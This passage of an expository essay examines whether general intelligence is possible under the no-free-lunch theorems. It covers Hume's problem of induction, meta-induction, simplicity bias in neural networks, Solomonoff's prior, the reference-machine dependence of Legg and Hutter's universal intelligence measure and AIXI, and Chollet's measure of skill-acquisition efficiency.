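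A learner that doesn't know what kind of order to expect can still hedge. It can divide its prior equally among 1,000 candidate predictors, and its total log loss will be at most 10 bits more than the best one's, since log₂ 1,000 is just under 10. If the list included the card counter, the learner would have little trouble with the dealer's deck. Hedging therefore lets a learner prepare for many kinds of order at once, with little extra loss on each. It doesn't fully answer Wolpert, because any finite list leaves out most kinds of order, and an infinite list needs unequal weights that somebody has to choose.

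Wolpert's rejoinder also gives only limited support to the argument against general intelligence, because it concerns what we can prove before seeing any evidence. If the world happens to contain the kinds of order that a learner is prepared for, the learner will do well, even if no one could have proved it in advance.

### Can anything justify a general learner?

David Hume raised the underlying problem in the eighteenth century. When we expect the future to resemble the past, we seem to assume that nature is uniform. We can't prove this by logic, because nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. Arguing for it from experience is circular, because learning from experience already relies on it. The no-free-lunch theorems make the point about logic precise for learning algorithms. Philosophers have tried to limit the consequences in three ways.

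Sterkenburg and Grünwald begin with the philosopher Elliott Sober's objection that Hume confused two claims. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not everyone has the same mother. Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply this to machine learning. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which is the set of hypotheses the user is willing to consider. The assumptions are in the model, so we should judge the algorithm by how well it does with whatever model it receives.

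One such algorithm, *empirical risk minimisation*, picks the classifier in the model that made the fewest mistakes on the data. If the examples are independent draws from a single source, its expected error on new draws exceeds that of the best classifier in the model by at most √(ln |F| / 2n), where |F| is the number of classifiers and n is the number of examples. With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picks the classifier with the most mistakes gets equally close to the worst one. A similar bound applies to cross-validation and anti-cross-validation. If ten methods are trained on half of 1,000 examples and tested on the other half, this simple form of cross-validation has an expected error within 4.8 points of the best method's, and anti-cross-validation has one within 4.8 points of the worst method's.

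These bounds hold for every possible source, yet they are consistent with the theorem that both procedures do equally well on average. If labels are random and the number of possible cases is very large, practically every classifier has an error near 50%, so it makes no difference whether a procedure chooses one near the best or the worst. Wolpert objects that such proofs fix the true function in advance and count errors over all cases, including those in the data. Turning them into a claim about unseen cases, given the data actually received, requires an assumption about which functions are likely.

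Sterkenburg and Grünwald's answer gives a reason to prefer sensible procedures once someone has supplied a good model, but it does not explain why the model is good. The usual reason is an earlier inference from experience, which had its own assumptions, and they concede that this leads back to Hume's problem. Relying on a supplied model also raises a difficulty for general intelligence, because if a person chooses a new model for each problem, much of the learner's breadth comes from that person. A learner that works alone must bring its own models, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that any algorithm with a fixed model fails in some situations where it would succeed with another model.

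The philosopher John Norton goes further and denies that there are any universal rules of induction. In his *material theory of induction*, an inference is justified by facts about its subject matter rather than by its form. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of one chemical element generally share a melting point. The same reasoning fails for wax, since "wax" covers many different mixtures. On this view, scientists can reason well without a principle about nature as a whole. A broadly capable learner would be one that knows many facts about many subjects, so experience would matter more than method.

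Norton's theory faces the same regress, because we also learned the fact about chemical elements by induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that he can escape it. Norton also rejects even the Bayesian rule for updating a prior, but they consider it a general method that takes local assumptions as input.

Gerhard Schurz, also a philosopher, offers a guarantee that needs no assumption about the world. His method, *meta-induction*, tracks how well all the available prediction methods have done and combines their forecasts, giving more weight to those with better records. Copying only the method with the best record so far is not enough, which is why the learner that keeps count does worse in the 0, 0, 1, 1 world than either of the rules it copies.

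Suppose instead that the learner starts with equal weights, multiplies a rule's weight by 0.93 whenever that rule is wrong, and gives each symbol a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by the rules that predict it. Over 1,000 symbols, the probability it gives to the correct symbol now averages about 49% in the 0, 0, 1, 1 world and still about 89% in the repeat and change worlds. With m methods and a known number n of predictions, a suitable factor in place of 0.93 keeps the learner's average error within √(ln m / (2n)) of the best method's on every possible sequence. For two methods and 1,000 predictions, this bound is 1.9 percentage points.

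The guarantee is relative to the methods on the list, so if they all do badly, the meta-inductivist does too. In a uniformly random world, every method is expected to score 50%. Schurz therefore adds that methods that extrapolate from past regularities have done best so far, which gives a meta-inductivist a reason to rely on them now. Their success is not guaranteed to continue, but if another method on the list becomes better, the meta-inductivist will not switch to it too late. Schurz also denies that the uniform distribution is a neutral starting point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report his argument that, over infinite strings, it gives probability 1 to the set of strings that no computer could produce, so someone who adopts it is certain from the start that the world is irregular.

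### Do real data and neural networks share a preference for simplicity?

The philosophical answers leave open the factual question of whether the problems people care about have some kind of order in common. If they do, a single learner with the right inductive bias could handle many of them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks are biased towards low-complexity answers.

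They first compressed a collection of Amazon reviews and a collection of recorded speech with an ordinary compression program. The reviews shrank to 393 megabytes and the speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the program needed to unpack them. When they shuffled the data before compressing it, the sizes were 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. Keeping the data in its original order therefore reduced the compressed size by more than half for the text but only about 14% for the speech. If all datasets of the original size were equally likely, the chance of a text collection compressing so well would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. This rules out a uniform distribution over datasets, though Wolpert never claimed that the distribution was uniform.

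They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem that explains why compression matters for learning. A classifier that predicts labels better than chance also compresses them, because one can store the classifier and record only the corrections. Random labels almost never compress, so a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can shorten the record of a million random yes-or-no labels by little more than 10,000 bits, or about 1%, before counting the classifier's own length.

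Goldblum and colleagues' most direct test of breadth used a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images. Its design is based on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. They gave the network tables of data on subjects such as online advertising clicks and airline delays, turning each entry in a row into one pixel. The network predicted well even though neither assumption makes sense for such tables.

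Goldblum and colleagues then calculated how much of this success simplicity could explain. With a prior that favours short descriptions, a network that compresses to few bits is unlikely to have fitted its data by luck. For example, if a network compresses to 5,000 bits and has trained on 100,000 examples, there is a 99% chance that its true error is at most 13 percentage points above its training error. The researchers report that such limits came close to the errors they measured. A learner with a narrow design can therefore have a bias that is useful well outside its intended field. But the researchers trained a new network for each table, so the result concerns the breadth of a learning method, not of a single trained system.

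Two other experiments looked for the preference in language models. In one, researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, ... from (2 + i) × i. The average probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. However, GPT-3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so this preference might have come from that experience.

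The other experiment separated the two by comparing trained and untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model. Each version produced 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, and the researchers measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Random strings averaged 98.36, and strings from untrained models averaged about 98.00. The trained models averaged between 46 and 61, with the largest model scoring lowest. The samples are so large that the difference between untrained models and chance is statistically certain, but it is only about 1% of the difference that training made. On this measure, almost all of the preference for simplicity came from experience of text, although some of a network's inductive bias may appear only in how it learns, which strings generated before training would not show.

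Goldblum and colleagues also question the idea that an expert must choose a suitable learner for each problem. If someone used 20,000 held-out examples to choose among 100 million models, there would be a more than 99% chance that the chosen model's true error was within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. They also combined two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and a larger network called ViT, and added a penalty for relying on the larger one.

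| Test set | GoogLeNet | ViT | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small) | 93.8% | 72.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small) | 75.2% | 48.1% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet (large) | 69.8% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two of the test sets and came within about three points of it on the third. It is a small version of the mixture of predictors in the coin example, where breadth reduces performance only slightly because the learner can work out from the data which specialist to rely on.

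People collect datasets when they expect to find patterns in them, so the datasets researchers study may be more orderly than the problems a learner could meet. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically what real-world datasets are like, and that their results may not hold for every dataset and model. They also note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computing for each input. A transformer may therefore fail to learn even a simple rule, one with a very short program, if that program takes a long time to run.

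### Finite resources and unlimited tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better. They present this as another way of stating the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a different argument. The no-free-lunch theorems hold even for learners with unlimited energy and computing time, because they depend on the data carrying no information about new cases. The energy argument, if sound, would apply even in a perfectly orderly world.

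The argument assumes that every task needs its own share of the energy, but one method often serves many tasks. A child who learns long multiplication doesn't divide their effort among infinitely many pairs of numbers, and Laplace's rule deals with every possible bias by keeping two totals. A learner also needn't prepare for every task in advance, since it can wait until a task arrives, and in a finite life it will meet only finitely many. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend building systems that adapt quickly to new tasks, which also relies on a learner being able to wait until a task arrives.

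Infinitely many tasks also cannot all count equally, because any equal weight above zero would make the total infinite. If one task has half the weight, the next a quarter, and so on, a system that masters the first ten covers more than 99.9% of the weight.

The argument does show that no finite system can perform every computable task perfectly, because a system with b bits of memory can't store and repeat an arbitrary string of more than b bits. This limit doesn't rule out competence across a very wide range of tasks.

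Goldfeder and colleagues have better support for a more modest claim, that breadth has drawbacks. Training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at some of them if they compete for the same parameters, an effect known as *negative transfer*. Some large models reduce this effect by sending each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues regard as specialisation inside an apparently general system. They also point out that planning in arbitrary environments can require an impractical amount of computing, and that a specialist can avoid the hardest cases by restricting what it handles.

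From this they conclude that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. That is plausible with equal resources, but a large generalist can still beat a small specialist, and how much performance a generalist loses by covering more tasks depends on how much the tasks have in common. In the coin example, the fixed rule's advantage on its own coin was about 4 bits in 841, because one method works for every bias. If two tasks have nothing in common and there are only enough resources for one, the generalist has to do worse than a specialist on at least one.

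## Can a universal prior give a measure of intelligence free of context?

A learner that hedges among infinitely many predictors must weight them unequally, and someone has to choose the weights. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed weights that seem not to depend on anyone's circumstances. They cover everything a computer could produce, and they halve with each extra bit of program length. Legg and Hutter use weights of this kind to define universal intelligence, so their measure can be free of context only if the weights are.

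### Solomonoff's prior

Imagine a universal computer that reads its program from a tape, one bit at a time, and prints 0s and 1s that it can't erase. Someone fills the tape by tossing a fair coin. Any particular 10-bit program has about one chance in a thousand of appearing at the start of the tape, and any particular 20-bit program about one in a million. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

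M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The sum runs over the programs p that make the computer print x, possibly followed by more symbols. ℓ(p) is the number of bits the computer has read by the time x is complete. Dividing M(x1) by M(x) gives the probability that the symbol after x is a 1. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a string gets more probability if a shorter program prints it, and also if more programs do. *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes the prior as a compromise between Occam's razor, which picks the simplest explanation, and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

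Apart from constant factors, M is the same as a weighted average of all computable sources, including the repeat world, the change world and every coin with a computable bias. If source i gives the string x a probability of μᵢ(x) and has weight wᵢ, the average is

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x).

Each weight wᵢ is 2^(−K), where K is the source's Kolmogorov complexity.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that such a mixture predicts almost as well as any source in it. No term of the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x). Taking logarithms,

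−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the mixture's total code length for x. The first term on the right is the code length of a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities, and the last term is K. The mixture therefore uses at most K more bits than this predictor, for any string of any length.

A predictor that knows a deterministic source is certain of every symbol, so its code length is zero and the mixture's is at most K bits. Each time the mixture gives the correct symbol a probability of a half or less, its code length grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most K times in an infinite string. For example, if the repeating string 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ... has a 30-bit program, the mixture makes at most 30 such mistakes on it.

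For a source that does involve chance, Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of the squared differences between the forecasts and the true probabilities is at most about 0.35K. With K = 100, the expected number of forecasts that differ from the true probability by more than ten percentage points is at most about 3,500, even if the predictions go on for ever. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of the theory, concludes that this solves the problem of an unknown environment for all prediction and classification.

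However, the bound doesn't show when the mistakes will come, and no computer can run the predictor. Sterkenburg uses Putnam's argument about learning machines to show that no predictor can be both computable and reliable on every computable pattern. Solomonoff's predictor is reliable on all of them, so it can't be computable. A computer can produce estimates of M(x) that rise towards the true value, but it can't in general calculate how close they are.

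### From prediction to a measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter extend the theory from predictors to agents, whose actions affect what happens next. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, then chooses an action. An *environment* μ is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but a good player will notice if they are biased and change the guess. Because an environment can reward anything, the single goal of collecting reward can stand for many goals.

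An agent π's score in an environment is V, its expected total reward. Over an endless future, this total could be infinite. Researchers usually avoid that by shrinking future rewards at a fixed rate, but this also limits how far ahead an agent plans, to only about 20 steps at a rate of 5% per step. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so that each environment determines how much early and late rewards matter.

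The scores then need weights, and Legg and Hutter give each environment the weight 2^(−K(μ)). The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the computable environments they admit.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. They think a test of intelligence should reward this preference on average, even if it sometimes leads to disaster. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Whoever says yes gets the note, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player might miss the pattern, say no to the thirteenth note and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard saying yes as the more intelligent choice, given what the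 player knew.

Agents also score higher on the measure if they plan ahead. In another of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two turns, but an agent that considers only the next reward will always rest. Legg and Hutter don't assume that humans would score especially well over all environments, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from human senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might do comparably well.

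*AIXI*, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts with the weight 2^(−K(μ)) on each environment and updates the weights after every observation. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Υ(π) equals π's expected reward in the mixture of all environments under these same starting weights, so AIXI maximises it by definition.

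### Free lunches under the universal prior

Under a uniform distribution, every classifier averages 50% on yes-or-no labels it hasn't seen. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that some classifier does better if the labels come from Solomonoff's prior. Suppose a learner has seen all but the last ten labels in a long list, and they were all 1. "Every label is 1" has a short program, whose share of the prior stays above a fixed amount however long the list is. If one of the last ten labels is 0, the program must record where the run of 1s ends, and the probability of such a list shrinks as its length grows, so 1 is the better guess. Lattimore and Hutter call their result "extremely weak" because it doesn't show that the advantage is large.

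They also describe a learner that adopts the simplest rule consistent with its data, which can do much better if the data are well chosen. Their example uses sixteen four-digit binary codes, each labelled with its first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight codes, all labelled 0, it will probably answer 0 for the other eight and get every one wrong. If it instead sees codes picked by coin toss, it will probably find the right rule.

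In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) prove a similar result for search. All search algorithms do equally well on the functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else if every position of the 1 is equally likely. The universal prior makes some positions more likely than others, because "the first point" takes a fixed number of bits to describe, whereas most of the |X| positions take about log₂|X| bits. By Igel and Toussaint's condition, some algorithm must then beat another once |X| is large enough. Everitt and colleagues show that this remains true when the score is the number of tries needed to find the maximum.

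The advantage is limited because these functions are simple but hard to search. The universal prior gives each of them a probability of at least c/|X|, where c is a constant that depends on the reference machine. Any algorithm, even one that no computer could run, therefore needs an average of at least c(|X| + 1)/2 tries to find the maximum. If c were 1/1,000, that would be 500 tries among 999,999 points and 500,000 tries among 999,999,999 points. The constant may be far smaller, so the bound means little in practice, but it shows that a preference for simplicity can't make search efficient in general. Search differs from prediction in that a searcher learns only about the points it tries, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

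With Lattimore and Hutter's result in mind, Wolpert objected that arguments from short programs simply assume one particular prior. Everitt and colleagues defend their prior by arguing that if some unknown program generated the problem, it is more natural to treat all programs alike than to treat all functions alike. But this still assumes uniformity, over programs instead of functions, and a program's length depends on the machine that runs it.

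### Dependence on the reference machine

The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. For any two universal machines A and B, there is a constant c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The constant c is the length of the longer of the two programs that translate between the machines. For a long enough string, c is small compared with the string's complexity. But the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure are powers of two, so a difference of c bits in complexity changes a weight by a factor of 2ᶜ.

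Suppose that chess takes 120 bits to describe on machine A and that a simple coin game takes 30. Machine B sets up chess if its program begins with twenty 0s. If the program begins with a 1, B runs the rest as A would. On B, chess therefore takes 20 bits and the coin game takes 31. B is just as universal as A, but chess has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as much weight on B. Suppose also that a chess specialist earns a reward of 1 at chess and nothing in the coin game, while a simple learner earns 1/2 in the coin game and nothing at chess. If we ignore all other environments, their scores are as follows.

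| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of chess | 2⁻¹²⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Weight of the coin game | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻³¹ |
| Specialist's score | 2⁻¹²⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Learner's score | 2⁻³¹ | 2⁻³² |

The learner is ahead by a factor of 2⁸⁹ on machine A, while the specialist is ahead by a factor of 4,096 on machine B. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which requires only that shortest description lengths on the two machines differ by no more than some constant, here at least 100 bits.

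Müller gives a more extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If a coin is tossed a million times, an ordinary machine will almost certainly give the resulting string a probability of about 2 to the power of minus a million. A machine that prints that string whenever its program begins with 0, and otherwise behaves normally, gives it a probability of more than a half.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple. Bill Hibbard argued in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. He also proved a no-free-lunch theorem for a version of the measure that uses finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory.

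### Does more data remove the dependence?

A common reply, and a good one for prediction, is that learners with different reference machines will agree once they have seen enough data. A universal prior remains universal when mixed with another computable source. Suppose the mixture gives 99.9% of the weight to a fair coin and 0.1% to the original prior. A learner with this prior starts out almost certain that its data are noise, but its total code length is never more than 10 bits above that of a learner with the original prior. On an endless run of 0s, it needs about ten more symbols to stop treating the data as coin flips.

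The reply does not help with any particular prediction, as Neth shows with a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. Suppose that "always 0" takes 20 bits to encode on one machine and "a thousand 0s, then always 1" takes 35, while on another machine the lengths are swapped. If these are the only two hypotheses, then after a thousand 0s the first machine's predictor gives odds of about 33,000 to 1 that the next symbol is 0, and the second's gives the same odds that it is 1. The observations don't reduce this disagreement, because they fit both hypotheses equally well. If the next symbol is 0, the second predictor loses about 15 bits and makes the same predictions as the first from then on. A change of machine that adds 100 bits of loss is therefore unimportant over a million predictions, but may be decisive when there are only fifty observations.

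Neth also argues that convergence conflicts with the usual reply to the problem of computability, which is that computers can approximate the prior. Different computable approximations don't always converge. By Putnam's construction, for any computable predictor there is a computable string that it never learns, and another predictor can have that string built in. Convergence is therefore guaranteed only for a prior that no computer can use, and if we use an approximation instead, data may not correct a bad choice of machine.

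### Agents that never find out

Convergence helps agents less than it helps predictors, because an agent doesn't always see its mistakes as a predictor does. If its prior is bad, it may avoid the actions that would show the prior to be wrong. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this can happen to AIXI. For any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and any small positive number ε, there is a universal prior under which AIXI keeps following π for as long as π's expected future reward, calculated under the original universal prior, is above ε.

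They construct this *dogmatic prior* from an environment ν that behaves exactly like the original universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it zero reward for ever. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

ν and ξ make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% confident in ν. Departing from π can earn a reward only in the other 1% of cases, so its expected value is less than 0.01. If following π is worth more than 0.01, the agent will keep following it.

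Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction of an endless string of 0s, and the policy π predicts 0 only every third time. Under a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI is right a third of the time, less often than someone tossing a coin. It soon expects every symbol to be 0, but it also believes that predicting 0 when π would not would end all future reward, so it never tests this belief. The prior gives a great deal of weight to an environment like the one with the gunman, which would get little weight under a prior based on an ordinary machine.

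Without some restriction on the reference machine, the intelligence measure can put agents in almost any order. For example, given the first action that AIXI takes with an ordinary prior, one can build an environment in which that action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. If a universal prior gives this environment 99% of the weight, that AIXI agent scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a universal prior under which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes.

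AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, whatever the machine, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every agent has this property. For any agent and any rival, they construct an environment that repeats the history up to the point where the two first act differently, then gives the agent the maximum reward forever and the rival nothing.

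*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to classes of environments that don't contain the universal mixture. It pairs each environment with a twin that behaves the same until the agent departs from π, and gives the twin much more weight.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration, for example by *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, then acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. This gives the agent a chance to discover that a feared punishment doesn't exist. But exploration can also lead the agent into a real trap. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can become optimal in the long run by falling into a trap, because every action is optimal once none makes any difference. A Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead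 will eventually act optimally even without extra exploration, if the environment always lets it recover from its mistakes. How much the choice of machine matters therefore depends on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### The search for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs are contrived. Allowing only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine would exclude Müller's machine with the million stored coin tosses, but not every dogmatic machine. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction needs little more than descriptions of the standard machine, ε and the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter also object that this restriction requires choosing a standard machine, which raises the same problem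 again.

Müller tried to do without a standard machine by weighting each machine according to how easily the others could imitate it. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate the one with the stored string, which needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary machine. He imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine so that it would imitate a second machine, then a third, and so on. If the process settled so that each machine came up a stable fraction of the time, those fractions would be natural weights.

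Müller proved that no stable fractions exist, because there is an endless sequence of machines, each more likely than the last to imitate the next, and the process can keep moving along it forever. He also gives a more general reason for the failure. Systematically renaming any machine's outputs produces a different machine, and nothing in the theory shows which names are right. He argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face at least this ambiguity. Stable fractions do exist for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

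### Does the theory justify a preference for simplicity?

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the measure would still need an argument for giving short programs more weight. Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs and succeeds on every computable source, but the proof of its success doesn't depend on that preference. It works for any set of positive weights. If someone gave half the total weight to the millionth program on a list and spread the rest over the others, the predictor would still converge to the truth on every computable source, though it might take longer.

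*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports Sterkenburg's conclusion that such defences of Occam's razor reduce to the assumption that the world is computable. If so, the argument is close to circular, because its supposed discovery about simplicity follows from assuming a computable world and giving every computable possibility some weight.

The assumption may well be true. Legg and Hutter say that no known law of physics is uncomputable, and that a computable approximation would probably be good enough even if one were. Sterkenburg considers the weaker aim of predicting nearly as well as any method people could actually use, whatever the world is like. The mixture of all computable predictors achieves this, but people couldn't use it because it isn't computable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's focus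 on decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

Michael Timothy Bennett traces the difficulty to embodiment. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), he argues that a program has no behaviour until a physical system interprets it, so a claim about the program's intelligence depends on that system. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), he adds that a rule's simplicity depends on how it is written, and any rule can be short in a suitable vocabulary. Whether the rule succeeds on new cases depends instead on what it allows. He thinks simple rules tend to work in practice because processes such as natural selection favour bodies in which widely useful rules have short forms.

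Bennett proposes preferring the *weakest* rule that fits the data, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, such rules generalised better than the shortest ones. But counting possibilities also requires a vocabulary, so his alternative still depends on context.

### Approximating the measure

Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly, even for a fixed machine, and no computer can run AIXI. Legg and Hutter regard Υ as a definition rather than a test, and suggest estimating it by running an agent in a large sample of randomly generated programs. Legg and Veness (2011) attempt this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and say that building a practical test is not straightforward.

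Complexity can be made computable by counting a program's running time as well as its length. The C-Test, an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, uses such a measure to grade letter puzzles. The puzzle "a, d, g, j" (answer: m) has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (answer: g) has a complexity of 12. The test uses only puzzles in which one pattern is much simpler than any alternative, so the answers depend less on the reference machine. But it covers only prediction, where the choice of machine matters least.

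Even an exact score would not show how an agent came by its ability. Leike and Hutter prove that a table listing what AIXI would do in its first k steps can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if k is large enough, because later rewards add very little to the score. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result, saying they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

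## Can intelligence be measured by how well a learner uses its priors and experience?

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet considers how an agent acquired its ability, because developers can give it skill at a known task through built-in knowledge or training data. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ-test question and writes the solution as a program. Chollet credits the engineer with intelligence, and considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

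Chollet proposes to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks that are new to them, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He presents this as a useful definition for AI research, not as the only correct one.

### Tasks and skill programs

In Chollet's account, a *task* is a set of programs that present situations and score the responses. Chess is a task, and a position on the board is a situation. The system under test produces a *skill program*, which responds to the situations. During training, the system produces a skill program, gets feedback on the program's response to one situation, updates itself and produces another. In the evaluation, the last skill program responds to new situations without the system, and its expected total score is its *skill*. A method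 for training neural networks is a system in this sense, and the trained network that plays one game is a skill program.

The *curriculum* is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training. Each task has a threshold θ, the level of skill that counts as a solution, and a value ω, the importance of reaching that level. The *scope* is the set of tasks, with their values, that the measure averages over.

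The remaining quantities use *relative* Kolmogorov complexity. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when it receives b as input. If b contains a, this length is close to zero. If b is irrelevant, it is about the same as H(a), the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, and let I₀ be the system before training. The system's *priors* for the task are

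P = [H(S) − H(S | I₀)] / H(S).

For example, if S is 1,000 bits long and producing S from the system takes another 900 bits, the priors are 0.1. Knowledge irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to the priors, so a chess learner with a built-in encyclopaedia of birds has about the same priors for chess as one without it.

*Experience* adds up the relevant information that was new to the system at each step of training:

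E = Σ [H(S | Iₜ) − H(S | Iₜ, dₜ)] / H(S).

Iₜ is the system at step t, and dₜ is the data it receives at that step. Noise adds nothing to the experience total. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears. Suppose a fast learner absorbs all it needs in 10 steps, and a slow learner needs 100 steps of the same curriculum. The last 90 steps add nothing to the fast learner's experience, but all 100 count for the slow one.

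*Generalisation difficulty* compares training with evaluation. Let R be the shortest skill program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Then

G = H(S | R, I₀) / H(S).

Chollet's text describes G as the share of S that R and I₀ explain, but his formula gives the unexplained share, and his argument depends on the formula's version.

Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The rule "true if above 0" is short and fits both points, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right, although it is longer. He concludes that preparing for an uncertain future conflicts with finding the shortest summary of the past.

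The example doesn't show that longer programs usually do better, since the short rule would have won if −0.1 had been false. But under this definition, if the shortest program that fits the training data also works in the evaluation, G is about zero and the task adds nothing to anyone's score. Legg and Hutter give continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 as an example of an intelligent answer, but it earns no credit on Chollet's measure.

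### The measure

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system over a scope as

Avg [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E)].

The average is over the tasks in the scope, and the sum is over the curricula C that bring the system to the threshold, each weighted by its probability p(C). Each task contributes its value times skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by priors plus experience. A second version replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

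The table compares three imaginary systems that reach the same skill on one task.

| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.67 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Hard-coded system | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Priors and experience can add up to less than 1 because a system may reach the threshold with a program other than the shortest one. The ratios assume that each system always succeeds. If the quick learner reached the threshold in only a quarter of its possible training runs, its score would drop to 0.42, below the slow learner's.

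The hard-coded system's priors lower its score in two ways. They increase the denominator, and they limit the numerator, because a system that already contains 90% of the solution leaves at most about 10% unexplained. The second effect is much larger here. If the difficulty had been 0.5, the hard-coded system would have scored 0.53, almost as much as the slow learner.

### How the ranking depends on choices

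Suppose the quick learner and the slow learner swap ratios on a second task. If the two tasks have equal value, the learners tie. Otherwise, the learner that does better on the more valuable task wins. Chollet accepts this, and calls the value of one scope over another entirely subjective.

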